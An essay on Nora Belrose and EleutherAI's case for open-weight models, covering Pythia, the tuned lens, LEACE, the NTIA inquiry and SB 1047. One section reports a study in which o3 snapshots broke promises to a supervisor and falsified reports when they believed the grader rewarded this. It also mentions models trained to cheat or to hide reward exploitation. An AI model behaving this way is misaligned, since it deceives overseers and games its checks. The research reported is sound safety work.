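# Nora Belrose and EleutherAI's case for open-weight AI models in public policy

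## Open weights, EleutherAI and Nora Belrose

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research institute that trains language models and gives them away, usually with the data and code behind them. Nora Belrose leads its work on interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally and how that produces its behaviour. Since 2023, EleutherAI and Belrose, writing for herself, have argued that AI becomes safer when people outside the companies that build it can examine and alter the models. Critics usually reply that some of those people will mean harm, and that nobody can take back a published model.

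### What publishing the weights changes

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it outputs. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how well it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of weights, also called parameters, so a "20B" model has about 20 billion. Anyone with the file of weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

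The developer of a closed model keeps that file. Outsiders type into a product or send requests through a programming interface (an API), and see only the output. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it and modify it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives a good account of the consequences. It reports on a federal inquiry by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

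People can adapt a published model in ways its developer never planned, mainly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a new model. In the report's chapter *Background*, NTIA gives a benign example, in which a user adds a language missing from the original training text, and a malign one, in which a user removes the model's safeguards and shares the result. Users can also get around the safeguards of closed models, either with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or by abusing the fine-tuning that some developers sell through their APIs. NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

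The developer of a published model also cannot see what people do with it or recall it. A hosting site can delete the file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to switch off. Very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so a legal demand to take one down is more likely to work than one against a small model on somebody's laptop.

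Running a model on their own machines appeals to hospitals and banks because they can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. It also means the developer can't see what people with worse intentions do with the model.

A fully open model is published with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that outsiders can study how it came to behave as it does or retrain it with changes. White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output). Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, calls this "full read-write access". The developer of a closed model has this access and its customers do not, but publishing the weights gives it to everyone. Structured access is a middle option in which a developer gives selected researchers deeper access without releasing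 the weights to the public.

Marginal risk is the risk an open-weight release adds to what closed models and other existing technology already pose. If a search engine turns up the same dangerous instructions as the model, the model adds no risk by providing them. NTIA also compares the release with open-weight models already in circulation, since a rule against publishing can do little about those. The agency warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another. It also warned that most research on what open-weight models can do uses models that are already out, so it gives a baseline for judging the next release but cannot measure that release's risk in advance. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release.

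### EleutherAI and its models

EleutherAI began as a reaction to a closed model. In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a startlingly capable language model for its time, but did not publish the weights. By EleutherAI's account, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a Discord server that July for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. According to *EleutherAI*, a history by participants (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and few were academic machine-learning researchers. They wanted a comparable model that the public could use and study, so that its dangers "would not be hidden behind closed doors".

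The plan drew safety objections from the start, and the group answered them in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It argued that some safety research needs access to the underlying model, that GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, and that secrecy was futile because OpenAI's paper had shown how simple the method was. The group claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI's paper appeared, but gave no calculation for that figure. They said they would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. The founding argument therefore covered only models of a kind that others had already built.

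The group first assembled a training corpus, the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of varied English text, and then trained a series of models.

| Model | Released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion |
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | early 2022 | 20 billion |
| Pythia | 2023 | eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion |

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, later told US senators that three of these models had each been "the largest open source language model in the world" when they came out. Phang and colleagues make a narrower claim, that GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest public English model of GPT-3's general design, and that only GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest of any type. Even this claim leaves out an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM, which was public before GPT-Neo but performed worse than much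 smaller models.

Volunteers did most of this work in their spare time, but many core members later left for jobs or started companies, and in early 2023 the group incorporated as a nonprofit. EleutherAI's *Year Two Preface* attributed the move away from volunteer work to the strain of doing research on top of a forty-hour week, and announced that over twenty regular contributors were working on research full time. The institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

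By then other organisations were publishing large models, and EleutherAI turned from supplying them to studying them. Pythia is the clearest product of that change and a good example of a fully open model. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models, two at each of eight sizes. They trained one of each pair on the Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. All eight models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order. The team saved 154 snapshots of each model, closely spaced over the first few hundred steps of training and then one every thousand steps. They published all of these with tools for reconstructing exactly which text a model had been trained on by any given point. They put consistency ahead of performance because a researcher comparing two models wants as few differences between them as possible.

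Two of their experiments show what this adds to the weights alone. In one, they went back to late snapshots and reran the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on the benchmark the team had targeted. Someone with only the finished weights could fine-tune them on altered text, but could not rerun part of the original training with one thing changed. In the other, they tested when in training a model starts to do better on questions whose key terms were common in its training text. For models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, the effect appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through. It was missing from earlier snapshots and largely missing from the smaller models.

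That last result is also a reason for some caution about using small models like Pythia's to draw conclusions about large ones. The biggest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, while the OPT and BLOOM families, which the team used for comparison, already went up to about 175 billion. The federal inquiry of 2024 concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters and the potential for serious harm to security or public health. Most of EleutherAI's releases are smaller than that, so the institute's arguments about rules for powerful open models largely concern models from other developers, such as Meta, Google and Mistral.

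### Belrose and Biderman

As of December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists Biderman as executive director, Belrose as head of interpretability and Aviya Skowron as head of policy and ethics. According to Mozilla's *Stella Biderman*, Biderman worked on most of the models above and on some that extended beyond EleutherAI, such as BLOOM and the protein-structure model OpenFold. Belrose's team has three members and works on the safety of open-weight models as well as interpretability.

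Belrose came to the policy debate as a technical researcher. FAR.AI's page on *Nora Belrose* lists two papers she worked on. The better known, from March 2023, introduced the tuned lens. A standard language model passes text through a stack of layers and predicts the next token (a word or part of one) at the end. The tuned lens uses a simple learned translation for each layer to turn that layer's activations, or intermediate results, into a prediction of the next token, so a researcher can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer. Belrose and her co-authors tested it on models of up to 20 billion parameters and found it more reliable than the logit lens, the earlier technique it built on. The method needs the activations at every layer, so a researcher who can see only a model's final text cannot use it.

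The other paper describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The researchers trained opponents that won by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing better Go.

EleutherAI's Pythia models use separate tables for turning tokens into numbers on the way in and numbers back into tokens on the way out. The Pythia team credited work by Belrose and colleagues for the idea that keeping these tables separate makes interpretability easier. Belrose also works on other developers' open models. Her profile on the model-hosting site Hugging Face shows updates to sparse autoencoders for SmolLM2, a small open model. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks meant to break a model's activations into separate features a person could understand. On her profile, she describes her interest as "building tools to read & control the minds of AI systems".

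### The public statements

Five documents carry most of the case. They have different authors, and only the first is Belrose's own.

- 16 September 2023: Belrose published *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. It was her contribution to an organised debate there on whether governments should halt AI development. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt also ran it on his blog, as *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*.

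- 24 October 2023: Biderman gave the statement *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* to the Senate's second AI Insight Forum. The date is in Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation* (2023). Four senators of both parties hosted 21 experts, among them the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and a director from the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation.

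- The week of 30 October 2023: around the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, released its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a public appeal that eventually drew 1,821 signatures. The signatories granted that people can abuse open models, but held that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Biderman and Skowron both signed with EleutherAI as their affiliation, though the text also acknowledges that signatories disagree about how developers should release open models, so a signature commits nobody to a particular release policy.

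- March 2024: EleutherAI, as an organisation, filed a comment with NTIA, which had asked for public views on open-weight models on 21 February. The agency received 332 comments.

- 8 August 2024: Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote jointly to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. They copied in the chairs of three Assembly committees and the governor's office. The three organisations signed it and no individuals did, so the letter is evidence of EleutherAI's position on the bill and not of Belrose's.

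## The argument that safety research needs access to model internals

### Belrose's white-box argument

Belrose opposed a government halt to AI development in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, starting from the need for feedback loops. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, she argued, so people working on alignment, the problem of making an AI behave as intended, have to observe a model's behavior, correct it and check the result. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She cited as a warning the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on and mostly did theory.

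The quality of the loop depends on what the researcher can see and change. Parents and animal trainers have a poor one because they can't observe which neurons are firing or how strongly they connect, and brain scans give only a coarse picture. They rely on rewards and role models instead. Belrose was struck by how well these crude methods work, since most people turn out reasonably pro-social. A neural network's developer can read every weight and activation and overwrite any of them, which she considered a far better position.

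Gradient descent, the standard training method, is her main example of what this access allows. The developer picks a score $L$ for how bad the model's output is, such as how far it falls short of what human raters prefer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how a small change to each weight would alter $L$, and the program moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

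$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of weights, $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes and $\eta$ is a small step size. Nobody can do this to a brain, and customers of a closed model can at most ask the developer to do it.

Belrose then made a stronger claim, that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick". She argued that if a model were secretly planning to kill its users, the plan would be encoded in the same weights and activations used to calculate the gradient. Since the plan does nothing to please human raters, training would almost surely weaken it. She noted that gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and compared it to the brain's reward system. That system also adjusts neural circuits directly, by simple rules, and reliably gives people empathy and parental instincts.

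### From the developer's access to public weights

None of this requires publishing model weights. OpenAI had full access to GPT-4's weights in 2023 and could have done all of this work privately. The argument supports public weights only if outsiders would find or fix things the developer would not, and if that benefit outweighs the misuse that publication allows.

Belrose did not supply this premise in her essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She came closest in a comment beneath it on the day it appeared, after another participant, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked whether she sympathised with companies that keep their weights private. She answered that there was a plausible case that publishing weights "enhances security-by-transparency", but she did not explain what outsiders would discover. She called misuse a real but generally exaggerated worry, and said she was inclined to favour publication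 "but with reservations". She also favoured open source "on purely normative grounds", which don't depend on safety.

Her other reason in that comment was that she thought wider distribution of AI capabilities would reduce the risk of "foom", a sudden runaway jump in what one AI can do. This mattered a great deal to her because she attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in the essay, to scenarios in which one AI or a handful pull far ahead before anyone can correct them. She expected a pause to make such a jump more likely, because chips would keep improving, by her estimate at least 16-fold over ten years, and developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended.

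Belrose also worried about a pause that every country obeyed, because enforcing it would take a powerful global authority. She put the chance of tyranny at a "ballpark 30-40%" if such efforts worked, but didn't show how she reached the figure.

The argument about power doesn't depend on outsiders doing safety research, so someone could accept it and still think that research belongs inside the companies. But it works only if open models stay fairly close to the best closed ones, because a published model that is years behind does little to limit the leading developer. Belrose also accepted some regulation. In the same comment, she supported rules triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities and an economist's proposal to make developers liable for harm from a runaway AI.

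### Biderman's case to the Senate

Biderman made the fuller argument for outside access a month later, in her Senate statement. Much of the statement asked for other things, chiefly public computing for researchers and clarity about copyright in training data. On research, she began with what outsiders can check in EleutherAI's models because the training text is public. Writers can search the text for their own work. Researchers can look for social biases in it and find out whether a model is producing something new or drawing on its training text.

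She told the senators that none of this is possible with closed models, and that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their limits. Under the heading "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden", she described the safety filters on popular commercial models as "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe". She also complained that different papers sometimes report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and that nobody can work out why unless the evaluation code, training data and set-up are public.

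Some of these checks can be done on a closed model, so "not possible" is too strong. Anyone can give the model the opening of a known text and see whether it continues word for word, or test its answers for bias. It is much harder to tell whether an unfamiliar sentence came from the training data, or which texts a bias came from.

The bigger problem is that publishing the weights would not answer most of Biderman's questions either, because they are about training data. She said that companies that still released their finished models openly were also starting to withhold how they trained them. Her argument is therefore good for fully open models like Pythia but much weaker for an open-weight model whose developer keeps the data private.

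### What researchers have done with access

Three projects by EleutherAI researchers, all from 2023, give the claim something more solid to rest on. They needed different kinds of access.

Pythia needed the most access because it relied on snapshots from throughout training and the exact order of the training text. Besides the experiments on gender bias and on questions with common key terms, the team used it to study memorisation, one of the subjects Biderman raised with the senators. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training data and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They found that a passage's position in the training order had very little effect on whether the model memorised it, so a developer can't protect private text by placing it early or late in the run. With only the finished weights and the data, a researcher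 could have found the memorised passages but not determined when the model saw them.

The tuned lens turns the activations at each layer into predictions of the next token, so it requires access to those activations but not to training records. Belrose and her co-authors found that they could use the sequence of predictions across layers to detect malicious inputs with high accuracy.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, goes further and changes what the model computes. Belrose, Biderman and their co-authors designed it to remove a concept, such as gender, from a model's activations so that no linear classifier can detect it. (A linear classifier adds up the activations with fixed weightings and makes its decision from the total.) They proved that this happens exactly when the average of the activations, $h$, is the same whether or not the concept is present:

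$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{concept present}] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{concept absent}]$$

LEACE erases a concept from a model's activations by calculating the smallest edit that makes the average activation the same for every label. A researcher first has to record activations for many labelled examples. To erase the concept throughout the network, they also have to write altered activations back into every layer while the model runs. The team used LEACE to measure how far language models rely on information about parts of speech, and to reduce gender bias in the representations produced by BERT, an older language model. LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover the concept, so a more complicated calculation might still recover it.

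Nobody could have done this work through a chat window. The three projects developed methods and answered scientific questions on fairly small models, but none found and repaired a dangerous fault in a widely used product. Researchers inside a large company could have done the same work. The projects do show that outsiders with access to model internals produced useful research and published it for others to use.

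### Access and understanding

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought Belrose was wrong to call neural networks white boxes. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, he compared a trained model to a program with "a billion unlabeled parameters and no documentation". He pointed out that interpretability researchers spend months on a single project, so it made no sense to say that people can analyse these systems "at essentially no cost".

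Belrose replied that running gradient descent costs essentially nothing and that she thought it sufficient for "good-enough alignment". She called her own interpretability work "icing on the cake". Anyone who feared that bad behaviour had survived underneath the fine-tuning could train a fresh network on text generated by the fine-tuned model, though she granted this would take a lot of computing. Byrnes answered that she had switched from discussing how to understand a model to discussing how to mould it. Byrnes argued that a box with plenty of knobs can still be opaque, while a simple thermostat with a broken dial is easy to understand but impossible to adjust.

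Byrnes had the stronger argument, at least about the word, but his view supports the case for outside research better than Belrose's does. If gradient descent is enough, outsiders have little to add, because the developer can apply it alone. But many more researchers would help if understanding even a small part of a model takes months of skilled work.

A harder problem for Belrose is that gradient descent improves whatever the developer measures, which may not be what the developer wants. Stein-Perlman raised this in 2023, listing an AI that plays "the training game" among the likely failures that read-write access would not prevent without great interpretability. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test for similar behavior.

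In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model might learn to do what its developers intend, while another might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and an OpenAI leadership that prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a given style. If both follow the grader, each copy should use the style its own grader rewards more often than the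 other copy does. The researchers repeated the experiment with users, and with a fictional EU law, in place of the leadership.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied the test to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They report that the pull towards the grader, averaged across 14 coding evaluations, grew over the run, while the pull between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

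They also tried it on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
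| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

This result counts against the claim that gradient descent is enough. Belrose's example was a murder plot, which earns the model no reward in training. Pursuing the grader's approval does earn reward, so gradient descent is unlikely to remove it and may well strengthen it. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only change what a model believes graders reward. In 2023 Belrose said she preferred to treat an AI's goals as a question of how its behaviour carries over to new situations, because people can test that. This experiment is such a test, and the late snapshot did badly on it. The result doesn't show how often the released o3, which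 had safety training, would behave this way.

The same study supports her more modest point that researchers need access. The team had to fine-tune the model at several stages of its training, which can't be done by prompting the finished model. They checked their method on open-weight models, including versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tasks. On one coding style, the pull towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading.

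### Access for selected outsiders

Most of the researchers on the reward-seeking study work for Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, and they studied snapshots of o3 that OpenAI had not published. Structured access may therefore provide the same research benefits without an irreversible release.

The most ambitious arrangement so far began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publicly share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators also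 have company equipment and workspace.

Deeper access does seem to have helped. In June, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5 mostly through the model's programming interface, running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. By November, METR had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

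The drawback appears in another document METR published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

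METR's evaluators can see things that published weights don't include, such as a company's internal records and unreleased models. The evaluators are probably more useful than the weights of last year's model for finding out whether the company's newest model is safe.

These access arrangements are much less useful to everyone else who studies AI. The company chooses who gets in, and it is unlikely to choose a graduate student with an unfashionable idea. Access can also end. Biderman told the senators about Baldur, a system for formal mathematical reasoning that academics built with Google on top of one of its private models. The academics lost access to it when the project finished. She had already objected to letting only developers and "company-approved outside audits" examine widely used systems, and EleutherAI still lists among its aims that the ability to study these models should not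 belong to a handful of companies. Other laboratories also can't repeat a test on a model without access to it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

Anthropic's own researchers have encountered this need. In 2025 they had four teams investigate a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this. The company later drew on methods from the exercise when auditing its products. That December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) publicly released a replica of the model and its datasets because they thought research on such audits would go better if more people had similar models to practise on.

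## What EleutherAI told the US government and California

In 2024 EleutherAI made its case to the US government and California, which were both considering rules for powerful AI models. A federal agency was asking whether the government should restrict the publication of weights at all. In California, where the legislature was already debating a bill, SB 1047, EleutherAI argued about legal duties and hardly mentioned research on model internals.

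### The federal inquiry

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful open-weight models. NTIA, a Commerce agency, ran the consultation, gave people 30 days to reply, and planned to use the replies in a report recommending policy to the president.

NTIA asked whether models as capable as the best closed ones were likely to become public, and which harms would be the most severe and the most likely. It also asked what tests could show about the risks, and whether anyone could regain control of weights that were already public. Finally, it asked whether the executive order's cut-off of $10^{26}$ calculations in training was a useful way to identify dangerous models.

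The lag between closed and open models matters because it gives officials time to see what a new capability does before it becomes public for good. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the lag at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes open models, counted only about eight months between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and an open model that rivalled it, Meta's Llama 2-70B. EleutherAI gave no estimate, but told NTIA that lack of money was the main thing holding open models back, and that a few rich backers could withdraw their support at any time.

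That answer fits awkwardly with EleutherAI's main recommendation. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI warned that restrictions on open weights are costly and bring comparatively little benefit. But if strong open models depend on a few wealthy backers, a rule that stopped those backers could achieve quite a lot, at least until a developer in another country filled the gap.

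EleutherAI's positive case was about the people who deploy a model. With an open model, they can decide what it may be used for, study its internal behaviour while it is in use, and check its training data for signs that it is unsafe for their purpose. They can also run it cheaply and keep medical or financial records private. Unlike Belrose's argument, this one doesn't depend on outsiders discovering anything about AI in general. A clinic only needs to know whether the model is safe for its own patients, which the original developer may never have tested. NTIA gave a similar example of a therapy chatbot's developer adding filters for harmful mental-health content that a general-purpose developer might not think of. However, inspecting the training data requires a fully open model, as Biderman's checks do.

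EleutherAI also had a good example against the idea that large companies could do all the safety research themselves. Google researchers who studied how language models memorise their training text wrote, in an early version of their paper, that the work would not have been possible without EleutherAI's release of the Pile and the GPT-Neo models. They had needed public data and public models even though Google had large models of its own.

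### The case for caution

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worries about people losing control of AI smarter than they are, wanted nearly the opposite rule. MIRI (2024) argued that a developer should publish a model's weights only if it can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. MIRI thought existing models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent for later ones.

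Its argument starts from the premise that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, or rule out a dangerous ability afterwards. New ways of prompting a model, fine-tuning it or building software around it can bring out abilities that the first tests missed. If that happens, the developer can still restrict a closed model, but can't restrict one whose weights are already published.

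MIRI did describe evidence that could support a release. A human tester would use every feasible enhancement to try to get the model to help with a dangerous task, such as developing a biological weapon. If the tester failed, and had good reason to think they had seen the model's full abilities, the developer could have some confidence that publishing the model would not help people do that harm. MIRI wanted outside evaluators to do some of this testing, and warned that a technique discovered later could still overturn the result.

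MIRI also saw a problem with using interpretability to justify a release. If researchers could explain how a model performs its tasks and show that it lacks the machinery for, say, finding security holes in software, that would be excellent evidence about a closed model. But once the weights are public, someone can fine-tune the model to add the missing ability, and the finding no longer applies to their copy. EleutherAI wants people to be able to change a model's internals, which limits what inspecting the original can guarantee.

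MIRI agreed with EleutherAI that open access lets many more outsiders study models and work on reducing the risks, and saw this as a reason to open up the models of the time. For more capable models, it preferred structured access and suggested that the government pay for it, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power.

OpenAI's objection was more practical. It told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hacking groups that were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could do this because the groups had to go through its servers. With the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines.

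NTIA also noted that the hackers had used closed models although open ones were available, which suggests that attackers don't always choose open weights. This doesn't answer OpenAI's point about control, but the effect of cutting attackers off depends on what they can switch to. In early 2024 the open alternatives were weaker than GPT-4, so losing access to it was a real setback.

### NTIA's decision to wait

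In its July 2024 report, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, partly because a ban would cut off the research needed to find out how dangerous they are. It also rejected a hands-off policy, which would have left the government less able to understand the risks or respond to them.

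NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence on specific dangers, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed. In an example in an appendix, officials track how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If it takes a specialised doctorate and suppliers face light regulation, the government does nothing. If a master's degree is enough and there are no legal limits on buying the materials, officials consider restricting that class of model or the materials. NTIA offered this only as an illustration, but it shows that restricting weights remained an option.

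NTIA accepted much of EleutherAI's case on research. It quoted the Google example and listed Belrose's LEACE paper among the studies that show what open weights make possible. It judged that access to weights is necessary for most useful testing, but not sufficient for the most thorough testing. It also wanted independent researchers to get access to some closed models, which is closer to what MIRI had asked for.

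The main disagreement was over whether developers should have to show that a release is safe, as MIRI wanted, or the government should have to show that it is dangerous, as NTIA wanted. Neither side could prove much in 2024, so putting the burden on the government left developers free to publish. EleutherAI got the result it wanted, but NTIA said only that the case for restrictions had not been made and did not endorse EleutherAI's view that they achieve little.

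Waiting makes sense only if someone is monitoring the risks, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Much of its plan was about building that capacity. Six months later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump took office and revoked the executive order behind the inquiry.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Wiener's bill covered any model, open or closed, that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. The developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, keep the ability to shut the model down, and test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included a chemical or biological attack with mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

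EleutherAI's own models were nowhere near this size. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{22}$$

That is less than one four-thousandth of the threshold, so the bill mattered to EleutherAI mainly through its effect on other developers' models.

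The bill was difficult for those companies because of how it treated modified copies. If someone fine-tuned a covered model using fewer than $3 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, the result counted as a derivative, and the original developer's safety duties extended to it. Above that level, whoever fine-tuned the model became the developer of a new covered model. A company that has published its weights can't inspect or refuse fine-tuning the way it could if customers had to use its servers, but the bill still expected it to plan for what others might do with the weights.

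### The joint letter

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face wanted significant changes to the bill's basic structure, but they did not ask Wiener to drop it. They supported its aims, called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation", and praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and start-ups.

The three organisations first objected to the phrase "reasonable assurance". The bill required developers to give reasonable assurance that their models and derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but explained only that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The organisations complained that this was a description of what the standard was not, and asked the legislature to define it with the help of open-source developers, academics and businesses. Their complaint was fair, because a company deciding whether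 to publish a model needs to know how much testing is enough.

They also argued that developers can't responsibly certify how other people will use a general-purpose tool. They wrote that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak, because a ransom note falls far short of a critical harm, and the bill excluded harms from information that people could readily find elsewhere. Their argument about derivatives was stronger. The bill required developers to name the tests and results that would provide reasonable assurance, and nobody can test a fine-tuned version that doesn't exist yet.

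In their letter on SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face argued for asking less of developers because a developer can't tell whether modified copies of a model will be dangerous. Based on its filing to NTIA, which was not about the bill, MIRI would treat that uncertainty as a reason to keep the weights private. Which position is more sensible depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, and the three organizations wrote almost nothing about that in their letter.

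The three organisations also objected to the wide discretion that a new Frontier Model Division would have had, from 2027, over which models the law covered. They expected computing to advance so quickly that start-ups and universities would soon pass the original threshold. They wanted a legal duty to update the criteria regularly, in consultation with the open-source community and others, and to relax them as models proved harmless.

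MIRI also wanted regulators to update such thresholds quickly, but in the other direction. It estimated that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. After $t$ months, a model as capable as one that originally needed $10^{26}$ calculations would need only

$$10^{26} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

which comes to about $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ after two years. A fixed threshold would therefore miss models that it was meant to catch. Both trends are real, so a number that stays put will cover more small developers and also let more dangerous models through. The bill dealt with part of the first problem by keeping the $100 million floor after 2027, which few universities could reach however cheap each calculation became.

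Finally, the organisations found the bill's definition of open source too narrow, since many developers publish weights with legal or technical limits on their use. They suggested working with a body such as the Open Source Initiative on a broader definition. The initiative was an odd choice, because its long-standing definition of open-source software rules out licences that restrict what the software can be used for.

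The letter never mentions interpretability. It comes closest when it says that researchers, civil society and regulators can more easily test open models and assess their risks. It leaves out Belrose's argument about reading and changing a model's internals, and Biderman's about training data. The letter defends the open-source community against legal risk, and that defense does not depend on anything Belrose has written about alignment.

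### Amendments and veto

Wiener replied to critics that the bill required large AI companies to do safety testing they had already promised to do. He also pointed out that small developers fell below the cost threshold, and that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. A duty to shut down every downloaded copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing open weights.

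On 15 August, a week after the letter, he announced a set of amendments. They met some of its requests.

| What the letter asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| A clear definition of "reasonable assurance" | Replaced it with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use |
| Duties that developers can realistically meet, especially for derivatives | Dropped criminal penalties for false statements to the regulator and exempted anyone who spent under $10 million on fine-tuning, but kept the original developer's duties for derivatives |
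| Limits on the Frontier Model Division's power over thresholds | Abolished the division and gave the power to another state agency, overseen by a board with a seat for the open-source community |
| A broader definition of open source | Made no announced change |

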